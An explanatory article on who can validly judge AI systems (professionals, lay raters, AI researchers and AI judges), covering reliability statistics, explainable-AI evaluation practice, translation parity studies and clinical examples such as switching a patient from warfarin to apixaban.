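# Domain Experts and AI Researchers as Judges of AI Systems

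## What does it mean to judge an AI system, and who can do it?

Evaluating an AI system means deciding whether its behaviour is good enough for some purpose. For a long time this was fairly simple, at least in fields that had experts. A bank built a fraud detector, its fraud analysts labelled a set of transactions as fraudulent or honest, and the bank counted how often the detector's output matched their labels. Huyen's *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* describes how human experts were the final judges of many models in this way, either in person or through judgements they had recorded beforehand.

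Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made AI systems harder to judge. They write whole paragraphs, and a medical or legal question can have several acceptable answers and many more that only look acceptable. The judge of those answers may be a practising professional, a member of the public, an AI researcher or another language model, and they do not all notice the same things.

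### One answer, four judges

In an invented case, an 82-year-old woman who weighs 58 kilograms takes warfarin, a blood thinner, because an irregular heartbeat puts her at risk of a stroke. Her doctor wants to move her to a newer drug, apixaban. Her INR, a blood test whose result rises as blood takes longer to clot, was 2.8 this morning. The clinic types all this into an AI system, which replies: "Stop warfarin today and start apixaban 5 mg twice a day tomorrow morning. You will no longer need regular INR tests."

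A pharmacist finds two errors in the reply, one in the timing and one in the dose. The US drug label, the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for apixaban, tells prescribers to stop warfarin and start apixaban only when the INR is below 2.0. *Management of Patients Treated with Direct Oral Anticoagulants in Clinical Practice*, a review, gives warfarin a half-life of 36 to 48 hours, so her INR will probably still be too high tomorrow, and two blood thinners will act at once for a while. Most patients take 5 mg of apixaban, but the label halves that for anyone who meets two of three conditions: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kilograms or less, or having raised blood creatinine, a sign of weak kidneys. She meets the first two. The reply's last sentence is true of patients who have already switched, which makes it more dangerous here, because she needs one more test before she starts.

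So the pharmacist can tell whether the reply is true and whether it is safe for this patient, though the answer is not always clear. If her INR had been 2.3, the same review would have allowed her to start the new drug at once or the next day, but under NHS Scotland's *Anticoagulant switching* table, prescribers wait until the INR is 2.0 or less. Two careful pharmacists could then give opposite verdicts, and it is hard to decide whose should count.

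The patient would catch neither error, but she can tell whether she understands the reply and what she would do after reading it. She might not know, for example, whether "stop today" includes this evening's tablet. A pharmacist may never notice that gap, because he or she fills it in without thinking. The person who has to act on the reply should judge whether it is usable, and that may be the patient at home or the doctor with ten minutes for the appointment.

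An AI researcher may not know that an INR of 2.0 matters, but will want to know whether the fault was a one-off. The researcher can run the question twenty times, change the INR to 1.6 and then to 4.0, delete the patient's age, and reword the request. If the advice stays the same whatever the INR, the model is not using the number, and similar faults may well occur with other drugs and lab results. The pharmacist cannot tell from one reply whether the fault is typical of how the model fails.

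The last judge is a second language model instructed to mark the first one's reply. If its instructions include the INR threshold and the dosing rule, it can check this reply and ten thousand others overnight. Otherwise, it relies on its training, and the first model may have learned its mistake from the same material. The details are easy to mix up. In *Guidance for the practical management of the direct oral anticoagulants (DOACs)*, the threshold is below 2 for apixaban but below 3 for rivaroxaban, a closely related drug. A judge using the rivaroxaban threshold would wrongly accept starting apixaban at an INR of 2.8.

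### The kinds of judge

The pharmacist is a domain expert, someone trained and practising in the field where the system is used. A domain user is anyone who will use the system in that field. Most domain users are domain experts, but a clinic receptionist who puts patients' questions to the system is a domain user without being an expert. A lay rater, such as the patient or a crowd worker paid by the task to rate replies, has no training in the domain or in AI. The AI researcher acts as a researcher proxy when he decides on the pharmacist's behalf that the reply is good enough.

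The word "non-specialist" causes confusion because it covers anyone without training in AI, including both the patient and the pharmacist. The patient has no medical training either, while the pharmacist knows more about warfarin than anyone who built the model. A claim that "non-specialists can evaluate AI" might be true of one and false of the other, so it helps to check which one the writer means. The categories also overlap, since some physicians write machine-learning code and some patients are retired nurses.

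An AI judge is a language model that scores the outputs of an AI system. It usually works from written criteria such as correctness, completeness, clarity or tone, as the ethnographic study *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes judges that assess replies one at a time, in pairs or in whole lists, with or without a correct answer for comparison. Several models can act as a jury, or a person can check the model's verdicts.

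Choosing among these judges partly means choosing what to measure. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of counting demeaning statements about social groups in a model's output. Sociolinguists are good at spotting the linguistic patterns, members of the groups know things from experience that the linguists may miss, and crowd workers cost least but may need more training. The patient in the blood-thinner case is like the group members because her expertise comes from being the person who reads the reply.

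### What there is to judge

So far the judge has been assessing a single output, one reply to one question. This is the easiest thing to show a professional, but judging it supports only a narrow conclusion.

Judging a system's behaviour over many cases, rather than a single reply, requires a sample. Suppose the model leaves out the INR in one of every 50 switches. A pharmacist who reads 20 replies has a 67 per cent chance of seeing no such error (0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times), and would need to read about 150 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The sample also has to resemble the real work. If every test patient is 60 years old with healthy kidneys, the dosing error never shows up.

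Many systems also explain their answers, and people can judge an explanation on at least two things. The pharmacist can tell whether the stated reasons are good pharmacology. But even an expert can't tell from reading the explanation whether those reasons had anything to do with how the model reached its answer. The researcher's test of changing the INR and seeing whether the advice changes gives better evidence of that.

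Finally, a system can be judged by its effect on a user's work. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) separates intrinsic evaluation, which looks at a text by itself, from extrinsic evaluation, which measures how the text affects people doing a task. The paper reports that intrinsic evaluation dominates the academic literature, but stresses the importance of extrinsic evaluation. The two can give different results. A system that is right 98 times in 100 might leave a clinic worse off if the staff stop checking its advice, and a mediocre one might help if it reminds a tired doctor to look at the patient's weight. Someone has to watch clinicians work with and without the system to find out whether it helps.

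### Four formats

Judges also need a procedure. Most evaluations use one of four, or a mixture.

A rubric is a list of written criteria, often with points attached. For the blood-thinner question, it might give two points for stopping warfarin, five for waiting until the INR is below 2.0, and three for the reduced dose. The reply above would score two out of ten. Anyone can trace a rubric's score back to particular faults, but the rubric covers only the faults its writer thought of.

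A questionnaire is a fixed set of items, usually answered on a rating scale, such as "I knew what to do next", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). It records a person's own report of a judgement or an experience. The patient might well answer 5 here because the reply is clear, but researchers need separate proof that answers like hers measure anything useful about the system.

In a blind pairwise comparison, the judge sees two replies to the same question, without knowing which system or person wrote each, and picks the better one. People often find this easier than giving a mark out of ten. But it only ranks the replies, so one will be picked as better even if both give a patient the same wrong advice.

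The fourth format measures how closely the output matches a reference answer that an expert has written or checked in advance. The expert has to do the work only once, but matching is difficult. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that two texts share, and Gehrmann and colleagues warn that a text can look much like the reference and mean something else. "Start apixaban when the INR is above 2.0" shares seven of its eight words with the correct instruction, which has "below" instead of "above". A good answer can also score poorly because it uses unexpected words or follows a different but respectable guideline.

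Any of the judges can use most of these formats. A language model can apply a rubric or choose between two replies. It can also fill in a questionnaire, but it is unclear what its answer to an item like "I knew what to do next" would measure.

### Reliability and validity

The usefulness of a set of judgements depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgements of the same thing agree, whether two pharmacists judge the same reply or one pharmacist judges it in March and again in June. Validity is how well a judgement measures what it is supposed to measure.

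*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses height to explain the difference between reliability and validity. Repeated measurements of a person with a decent ruler vary a little, because of the angle or a slip of the hand, but their average approaches the true height. This random error is a problem of reliability. Heights on dating profiles have a systematic error, which is a problem of validity. People exaggerate, so the errors lean one way, and averaging a thousand profiles does not remove the bias.

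Raters can agree and all be wrong when they share a source of error. Ten lay raters may all accept the blood-thinner reply because it is short and confident. Their ratings would be perfectly reliable, but only as a measure of how the reply sounds. Experts can share errors too. Ten pharmacists will all pass the 5 mg dose if the form they are given leaves out the patient's age and weight. Two AI judges may agree just because they run on the same underlying model.

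Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark point out in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that the reliability of scores limits how valid they can be. If the scores mostly reflect who did the scoring, they are a poor measure of the replies.

Validity is much harder to check than reliability, since there is often no true score to compare with. Wallach and colleagues recommend first defining what is being measured. "Safe" is too vague to score, but a pharmacist can dispute "Does not lead the patient to take apixaban while her INR is 2.0 or above" before anyone builds a test around it. Several partial checks come next: whether the definition leaves out something important, such as kidney function; whether scores rise simply because a reply is longer or more polite; and whether low scores predict the prescribing errors that the clinic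 later records. A common check on AI judges is whether their scores correlate with human ones, but Chehbouni and colleagues object that this helps only if the human scores were valid.

### Kappa

The simplest measure of reliability is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two raters give the same verdict. But two raters who accept nearly everything will agree nearly all the time, even if neither reads what they are rating. Kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

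Suppose two pharmacists each accept or reject the same 100 replies.

| | Second accepts | Second rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First accepts | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| First rejects | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 15 = 75 replies, so raw agreement is 0.75. Now imagine that each keeps the same acceptance rate but hands out verdicts at random. Both would accept 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525 of the replies and both would reject 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075, which makes a chance agreement of 0.60. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond it:

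kappa = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. On a common scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, 0.375 is "fair". McHugh, in a guide for medical researchers, considers that scale too generous and treats anything under 0.60 as inadequate. The figure is also imprecise because it is based on only 100 replies, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.59.

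*Understanding interobserver agreement* (2005) notes that kappa depends on how common the finding is. This matters for AI systems, because most of their answers may be fine. Suppose the two pharmacists both accept 72 replies, both reject 3 and disagree on 25, with the first accepting 84 in total and the second 85. Raw agreement is still 0.75, but chance agreement rises to about 0.74 and kappa falls to roughly 0.05. Kappa also subtracts chance agreement on the assumption that raters guess, which trained pharmacists mostly do not. McHugh advises reporting both raw agreement and kappa, which seems right. Neither can show who was correct, and Cohen remarked that typically "there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments".

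### The intraclass correlation

When raters score on a scale, researchers often measure their agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated, rather than from differences between raters or from noise. The closer the ICC is to 1, the more a reply's score depends on the reply rather than on who rated it or on chance.

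Suppose two pharmacists give four replies marks out of ten. The first gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the second gives 3, 5, 7 and 9, always one point higher. The variance (the usual measure of spread) between the replies is 6.67 and the variance between the pharmacists is 0.5, so the ICC is 6.67 / (6.67 + 0.5), or 0.93. Some versions of the ICC ignore a constant gap between raters and measure only whether their scores rise and fall together. Those versions give these two pharmacists a perfect ICC of 1. The stricter version is the right one if a clinic will approve any reply that scores seven or more, because the third reply passes with the second pharmacist and fails with the first.

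If the same two pharmacists then score four replies of similar quality, the first might give 6, 7, 6 and 7, and the second 7, 8, 7 and 8. They still differ by one point on each reply, but the variance between the replies has shrunk to 0.33 and the ICC drops to 0.40. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) suggests calling values above 0.90 "excellent" and values below 0.50 "poor", so the pair's reliability has fallen from excellent to poor without either of them marking any differently. Averaging their two scores would raise the ICC to 0.57. A low ICC can therefore mean that the raters disagree, or only that the replies were much alike. The paper advises testing at least 30 varied items with at least three raters before reading much into a low value.

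## Why do AI researchers stand in for professionals, and what is lost?

The people who build an AI system see its replies first, and they constantly have to decide whether the latest version is better than the last. If the system is for pharmacists, they can't call one in each time, so they read some replies, try a few awkward questions and judge for themselves. This is a normal part of building software, but it becomes a problem when their opinion is also the only evidence that the system is good enough for pharmacists.

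### The complaint from explainable AI

Some of the sharpest criticism of this habit comes from explainable AI, a field that develops ways to show people why a model gave a particular output. A typical method might highlight the test results that led a model to predict a stroke. This is useful only if a doctor understands the highlighting, so researchers in this field have an obvious reason to test their work on people.

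Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argued in *Explainable AI* that most researchers in explainable AI were building explanations for themselves rather than for users. The phrase "inmates running the asylum" in the paper's subtitle comes from the software designer Alan Cooper, who blamed bad software on programmers who design for people like themselves. AI researchers know their models so well that they have trouble telling whether an explanation would make sense to someone else.

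Miller and colleagues checked the reading list of a 2017 workshop on the subject. They judged 17 of the papers on topic, and 14 of those had a method that someone could have tested. Four of the 14 used data from studies of human behaviour in their evaluation. They called this a light survey, and 14 papers are too few to show much about a whole field.

Their argument from psychology is more persuasive. People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. "Mr Jones opened the window because he was hot" doesn't help someone who wonders why he didn't turn on the air conditioning. A doctor who asks why a model recommended apixaban may want to know why it didn't recommend rivaroxaban, and a list of the patient details that most influenced the model may not answer that. People also expect one or two causes rather than the full chain. AI specialists tend to ask different questions,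 mostly about debugging, reliability and validation, as Prentzas, Kakas and Pattichis (2023) point out in *Explainable AI applications in the Medical Domain*.

Asking users which explanations they like isn't enough either, because they may like one that is wrong. Miller and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred simple explanations to more probable ones.

### Three levels of evaluation

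*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes three ways to test an explanation, from most to least expensive. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia, and the explanation for its prediction is a small decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions.

In application-grounded evaluation, doctors use the tree to diagnose patients, or do a shorter version of that task, and the researchers measure whether the doctors diagnose better or catch more of the model's errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want to measure how much an explanation written by a person would have helped, as a baseline. Application-grounded evaluation gives the strongest evidence because it tests the system on its intended task. It is also the most expensive kind, because it requires doctors' time and careful experimental design.

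Human-grounded evaluation replaces doctors with lay people and diagnosis with a simpler task. Participants might choose the clearer of two explanations, predict the model's output from its explanation, or say what would have to change about a patient for the model to reach a different answer. Lay people are cheaper and much easier to find, but researchers need reason to think the simpler task keeps what makes the real one difficult. A doctor at a bedside may have seconds to read an explanation, while a volunteer at home has no time limit. Doctors also group symptoms and diseases into familiar units, so a decision tree that baffles a volunteer may be easy for them.

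Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. The researchers choose a formal measure, such as the number of branches in a decision tree, and show that their method scores well on it. This requires little more than computer time. It makes most sense once experiments with people have shown that trees with fewer branches are easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept it for early-stage methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

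Each easier test therefore needs results from a more demanding one to back it up. Doshi-Velez and Kim admitted that few such results existed. They imagined a large table with real tasks down the side and methods along the top, where one cell might record how well a shallow decision tree helps doctors spot pneumonia in patients under 30. With enough cells filled in, researchers could predict which methods would suit a new task, but filling each cell requires an experiment in a real application.

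A researcher who reads an explanation and finds it clear hasn't tested it with doctors at work, in a controlled task, or against a formal measure. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that much of the field's evaluation rests on this kind of judgment, which they describe as "you'll know it when you see it". They don't dismiss it entirely, because an explanation that makes sense to nobody is clearly a bad one, but they argue that the test should match the claim. A researcher can show that a decision tree is smaller by counting its branches, but needs doctors to test whether an explanation helps them. The same rule applies equally to a chatbot's replies.

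### How common is substitution?

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of academic papers. They found 18,254 papers on explainability. Only 253 had wording in the title or abstract that suggested people had helped to evaluate the method. Three readers scored each of these, threw out 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254, included some kind of human study.

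The true share is almost certainly higher. The search looked for "human" or "user" next to words like "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study". It would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study", or one that reported that twelve radiologists had tried the system. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the figure to just 7 per cent. But the smaller surveys they cite found higher shares than that. In one survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five tested the method with users. In another, 8 of 25 did. The four out of 14 in Miller's survey is in the same range, although Suh and colleagues mistakenly report that none of those papers had any testing. A fifth to a third seems a better guess than 1 per cent, at least for the kinds of paper in those surveys.

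Papers without a human study usually report the algorithm's performance and show a few sample outputs. Many imply that an explanation is obviously clear because it is short or in plain English. In these cases the researcher stands in for the user, often without saying so.

A human study doesn't guarantee a suitable judge either. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't give the number of participants, and many didn't report their expertise or relationship to the authors. Some studies had only two or three domain experts, and many recruited college students to judge tools meant for doctors, pilots or security analysts. Medicine has plenty of professionals, but Prentzas and colleagues found that very few of the 198 papers they reviewed on explainable AI for medical decisions reported any participation by physicians.

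### Who gets called an expert

A paper may report that experts judged a system without making clear who they were. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 machine-learning publications that involved experts or non-experts. In 51 of them they found no explicit account of what made someone an expert or a non-expert, and for 29 they couldn't infer one either. One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Other papers were much more specific, describing their experts as board-certified dermatologists or as engineers with over ten years of experience maintaining machines. Díaz and Smith searched titles for terms such as "domain expert", so the papers they reviewed were ones that emphasized expertise. Papers that mention experts only in passing may well be vaguer.

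Sometimes a paper's authors act as the experts. Frens, Walker and Hsieh (2018), in *Supporting Answerers with Feedback in Social Q&A*, studied Brainly, a website where students answer each other's homework questions. They paid crowd workers to rate answers on three criteria, such as whether the student who asked could understand the answer. To check these ratings, the authors rated 50 of the answers themselves and called the results "expert ratings". The two sets had a correlation of 0.62 (the maximum is 1), and the authors concluded that the crowd's ratings were accurate.

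They were experts in the criteria, which they had drawn up from research on classroom teaching. But the star ratings given by the website's own users had a correlation of only 0.23 with the crowd's ratings. The gap between 0.62 and 0.23 exaggerates the difference, because the lower figure comes from a different set of answers, which the crowd had rated without the criteria, and because 87 per cent of the users' ratings were five stars, which leaves little variation to match. In the interviews, which are better evidence, students agreed with the criteria in principle but often rejected the ratings because the person who asked had only wanted a quick answer.

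Research on machine translation has had the same confusion over who is called an expert. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, note that an influential 2009 study compared crowd workers with developers of translation software, whom it treated as the experts. The crowd workers did well, which helped to justify using them from then on. But most of the developers were not professional translators, so the study had compared one substitute for translators with another.

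### Errors that only training reveals

In 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their software had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese to English. Their judges were bilingual crowd workers. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) tested the claim again with two professional translators and three researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, all of whom could read both languages. They saw each Chinese sentence with three English versions, by a professional translator, Microsoft's system and Google Translate, and ranked the versions from best to worst.

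The main results cover 299 sentences from articles originally written in Chinese. A statistical method called TrueSkill turned the rankings into scores, where higher is better.

| | Professional translators | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 2.25 | 1.32 |
| Microsoft | 1.20 | 0.94 |
| Google Translate | −3.46 | −2.27 |
| Kappa within the group | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The professionals put the human translation well ahead of Microsoft's, while the researchers put it only slightly ahead, by a margin that was not statistically significant. With only the researchers' judgments, Microsoft's claim would have looked reasonable. Läubli and colleagues later found significantly fewer errors in the human translations, so the professionals were probably noticing a real difference in quality.

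Both groups still ranked the three versions in the same order, with Google Translate far behind. The researchers could recognize a bad translation but had trouble telling a good one from a slightly better one. If that holds elsewhere, researchers are decent substitutes for professionals while a system is poor but become less useful as it improves. Läubli and colleagues raise a similar worry about crowd workers, because the studies that supported using them tested older, weaker translation systems.

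The study was very small, with three researchers and two professionals, and one of the researchers finished only 18 of the 49 articles in the full test. All three researchers were native Chinese speakers judging English, while one of the professionals was a native English speaker. Some of the gap may therefore come from knowledge of English rather than training in translation. The professionals' kappa of 0.25 is also well below McHugh's minimum of 0.60.

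Direct comparisons like this one, with researchers and professionals judging the same outputs, are very rare. Toral and colleagues believed they were the first to compare how well professional translators and non-professionals agree when they judge machine translation. A comparison with five people and one pair of languages provides little evidence about medicine or law. Most other evidence on substitution is indirect because the studies include only one of the two groups.

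In *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026), stroke experts checked details that both a language model and non-expert staff had extracted from patients' charts. The experts' agreement (kappa) on whether a patient had received a clot-dissolving drug was at least 0.82 with the model and zero with the staff. This is weaker evidence that untrained people miss things than it appears, because the experts saw only cases where the model and the staff had given different answers. Anyone who sided with the model in those cases had to disagree with the staff, so we can infer little from the low figure about how often the staff were wrong overall. For one procedure, a widening of the arteries in the brain, the experts sided with the staff instead. The staff were also not AI researchers, who would presumably know even less about strokes.

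### Different criteria

A researcher may also look for the wrong things. In *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked five dietitians and five maths teachers how they would judge a language model's answers to questions in their field. They gave the same task to lay people who had used a dietitian or a tutor, and to a language model. All of them wrote criteria after reading the question, then revised them after seeing three answers.

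One person who wanted to control their blood sugar asked about a breakfast cereal. A dietitian wanted the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20 per cent of the daily value of added sugar and at least 10 per cent of the daily values of fibre and protein. A lay user wanted it to include high-fibre foods. The language model's criterion was that the answer include "potential cereal substitutions", which almost any answer would satisfy.

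A researcher writing a rubric for this question could look up the sugar threshold, but would find it harder to know what else the system should ask. For a question about Crohn's disease, a bowel condition, one dietitian wanted the system to ask which medicines and supplements the person was taking. Three of the five wanted it to ask about weight-loss goals before recommending a diet. Someone who has never advised a patient may not think of these questions, and would then leave them out of the rubric.

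The experts overlooked things too. Lay users asked for diagrams to help students follow the maths, but none of the teachers did. Only the language model's criteria covered whether an explanation suited the student's school year. A precise criterion can also be wrong. Another dietitian wanted breakfasts with at least 8 grams of protein. The US daily value is 50 grams, so a cereal with 6 grams would meet the first dietitian's criterion but not the second's.

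No AI researchers took part, so the study can't show what criteria they would have written. Their criteria might have resembled those of the lay users, or those of the language model, which mostly checked that the answer followed the instructions. The study also didn't test whether the experts' criteria led to better verdicts. But it did show that people with different backgrounds look for different things, which is reason enough to doubt a rubric written entirely by researchers.

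### A stake in the result

Developers want their system to work, so when they are unsure about a reply, they may repeatedly give it the benefit of the doubt without being dishonest.

There is good evidence that evaluations leave room for this bias, but much less on how far it shifts the scores. Suh and colleagues found that many papers didn't disclose how participants were connected to the authors. They also describe papers that asked people to compare the authors' explanation with an obviously worse one, containing grammatical errors or faulty logic, so the new method could hardly lose. Measuring the bias would require developers and outsiders with similar training to score the same outputs without knowing which system had produced them.

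The translation study suggests that researchers can be lenient even when they have no stake in the system they are judging. The researchers in that study were judging software from Microsoft and Google, and they still saw a smaller gap between machine and human translation than the professionals did.

Professionals can also misjudge a system they helped to build. Suh and colleagues cite research in which domain experts were vastly overconfident about how well they understood explanation methods they had helped to create. A pharmacist who has spent a year on the development team also has a stake in the system and may have grown used to its wording.

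### Not knowing the setting

The last problem is that the way researchers design a test can mislead even a professional judge. Läubli and colleagues showed professional translators pairs of English translations, one by a human and one by Microsoft's system, and asked which better conveyed the meaning of the Chinese original. Some pairs were single sentences and others were whole news articles.

With single sentences, the judges preferred the machine 49.5 per cent of the time and the human 41.4 per cent, which was not a significant difference. With whole articles, they preferred the machine 37.0 per cent of the time and the human 52.0 per cent, which was significant. Training can't explain the change, because the judges had professional training in both conditions.

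One article covered a festival in Hong Kong. The machine's output named it the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in the headline and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next sentence. Anyone reading the article would notice that the names didn't match, but a judge who saw only one of the sentences would have less evidence of an error.

Researchers tested single sentences because most translation software worked on one sentence at a time. But people read whole articles, and human translators take the rest of the article into account when they translate a sentence, so the test suited the software better than it suited the work of translation.

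Doshi-Velez and Kim give a medical example of the same kind of mistake. A system might choose treatments that lower cholesterol as much as possible without accounting for whether patients will keep taking them. Doctors who scored the treatments only for their effect on cholesterol would approve of them, even if patients were likely to stop taking them. A doctor could point out this problem while the researchers were still planning the system, but Díaz and Smith found only four instances in the 112 publications they examined where experts had helped decide what a system should predict and how people should use it.

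### When a researcher is good enough

Professionals are expensive and busy, and a study with human participants often needs approval from an ethics board. A team that waited for such a study after every change would progress very slowly. Despite their criticism, Miller and colleagues don't want every paper on explainable AI to include an experiment on people, and they accept cheaper substitutes, especially for methods in early development.

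Early prototypes also tend to fail in ways that anyone can see. A researcher doesn't need pharmacy training to reject a system that ignores half the question or contradicts itself. In the translation study, the researchers could tell that Google Translate was the worst of the three. A researcher's rejection is therefore more reliable than a researcher's approval, so it makes sense for researchers to weed out the bad versions and save the professionals' time for the ones that look good.

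Researchers have their strongest case for standing in for professionals when a professional has already written down the right answer. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested language models on South Korean fire-safety law in *Beyond Case Law*. They collected 876 questions that people had sent to a government website, along with the National Fire Agency's official replies. One person asked whether an open-air corridor counts towards the floor area used to decide whether a storey is "windowless", a legal category with stricter fire-safety requirements. The answer depends on a definition in a separate building regulation.

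An AI judge, GPT-4o, marked the models' answers as correct or incorrect by comparing them with the official ones. To check the judge, two of the authors, both data scientists, independently marked a set of answers. They argue that the task didn't require specialised legal expertise because they had the official answer and the relevant regulations in front of them. Their kappa was very high at 0.88, compared with 0.25 for the professional translators.

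The two figures can't be used to compare data scientists with translators fairly, because the two groups did different tasks. In the fire-safety study, Chae and colleagues only had to decide whether an answer matched one that a Fire Agency officer had already written, so the legal expertise came from the officers. The translators had to rank three versions without a reference to check them against.

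The 0.88 shows that two people could apply the official answers consistently, but not that a fire-safety lawyer would have given the same marks. The two raters worked on the same project and read the same documents, so they could easily have shared a misunderstanding. If an official answer was wrong, or out of date after the 2022 reform of the fire codes, both would probably have marked a wrong answer as right.

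Answers that go beyond the reference answer are harder to judge. Suppose a reference answer on switching blood thinners says only to wait until the INR is below 2.0, and a model's reply adds a warning about an antifungal drug. A researcher can check the part about the INR, but the reference doesn't cover the warning, and the researcher may not know whether it is sound.

Something similar happened in the fire-safety study. The AI judge and the authors agreed on 88.3 per cent of the answers (a kappa of about 0.74). In nearly all their disagreements, the authors accepted an answer that the AI judge had rejected. This happened for 10.8 per cent of the answers, and the reverse for 0.9 per cent. Chae and colleagues concluded that the AI judge was too strict, and that it mostly went wrong when the official answer was brief and the model's answer was more specific.

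That may well be right, since the authors had the regulations to check the extra details against. But the researchers in the translation study were more lenient than the professionals, and the same could be true here. The authors decided that the AI judge was too strict by comparing its marks with their own, and no lawyer or fire officer marked the models' answers. A fire officer could settle much of this by marking the answers on which the authors and the AI judge disagreed, which were fewer than one in eight. The officer should also mark some of the answers on which they agreed, in case both made the same mistake.

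## What do professionals miss that AI researchers notice?

A fire officer who marks one answer can tell whether it follows the fire code, but not whether the model would give the same answer if asked again. Checking this takes repeated tests, which AI researchers routinely run. Researchers are often poor substitutes for professionals, but their experience with repeated testing is a good reason to keep them among the judges.

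### Faults that a single answer hides

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US doctors were given a customised version of GPT-4 to help them diagnose written cases. It sometimes suggested different diagnoses to different doctors for the same case, but none of them could have noticed because each saw only the answer they were given.

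Answers also change with whatever else the user types. Some doctors in the trial gave the model only the case, while others also pasted in their own diagnoses. In 58 cases that the researchers later checked, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the doctor had included them, and 3 per cent of the time otherwise. A doctor who saw their own diagnoses in the model's list would reasonably take this as independent support. Only a comparison between the two groups shows that the model was partly repeating what the doctor had told it.

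Patients can have the same effect. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 exam cases, three times each. All six became markedly less accurate when a simulated patient gave a biased account of the illness.

A model may also have seen the test questions during training, so a correct answer might show memory rather than skill, and a professional can't tell which. Researchers can check by using questions that appeared after the model's training ended, as Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did for skin disease in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. GPT-5 correctly answered 92.7 per cent of questions from public tests, but only 77.1 per cent of those based on case reports from 2025 or later. Memory may explain only part of that gap, because the public questions were multiple choice and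 the new ones weren't.

Other faults look like ordinary mistakes until someone counts them. In one experiment in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), a model chose between a wrong answer labelled as the AI's and a correct one labelled as a physician's. It kept the AI's answer in 70.7 per cent of trials when that answer came first and 68.5 per cent when it came second, so the order hardly mattered. Removing the labels made only a modest difference, which suggests they explain a small part of the problem. A doctor who saw the model keep one wrong answer could not tell how often it did so, or whether the order or the labels affected its choice.

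Unequal treatment of patients is hard to see for the same reason. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) notes that language models can recommend different care to people from different social backgrounds. Each recommendation may be defensible by itself. The pattern appears only when someone changes the patient's background, keeps the symptoms the same and compares many answers.

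Researchers still need professionals to interpret these tests. A researcher can show that two runs produced different lists of diagnoses, but a doctor has to say whether the difference would change the treatment.

### What clinicians couldn't say

Professionals may also have trouble saying what they need from an AI system. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed a Norwegian development team for 18 months. The team's model predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Specialists usually can't diagnose the condition confidently until a child is one or two years old, and they rely heavily on a gut feeling from watching the child move.

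The developers feared that clinicians would reject a number without an explanation, so they asked clinicians what explanation would make them trust it. The clinicians couldn't say, even when they saw mock-ups. They knew little about AI and were busy thinking about their patients.

The team then showed three clinicians the prediction with no explanation, hoping that their questions would reveal what was missing. The model predicted a risk of 1 per cent for the first infant, the clinicians agreed, and the discussion ended. It predicted 1 per cent for the next infant too, but this time the clinicians were slightly worried. One of them, Hanne, asked to see what the model had detected in the video.

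The developers also spent three days watching the clinicians work. When the clinicians disagreed about an infant, one of them replayed a ten-second clip, mostly pointing and making suggestive noises, until her colleagues saw the sign she had noticed. This gave the developers the idea for a graph of the predicted risk in each five seconds of video, so that clinicians could go back to the worrying parts and judge for themselves.

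The graph worked well, at least at getting clinicians to engage with the predictions. For the eighth infant, the model predicted a 76 per cent risk when the clinicians thought the risk was low. Hanne reacted by asking, "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and assessed the infant's movements further. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the child more closely.

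The developers wanted technical explanations of the model and expected clinicians to want them too, which is the usual danger when researchers stand in for professionals. But asking the professionals hadn't worked either. Sporsem and colleagues mention an earlier study that found interviews more efficient than focus groups or surveys for learning what explanations people need, though that study didn't try observation.

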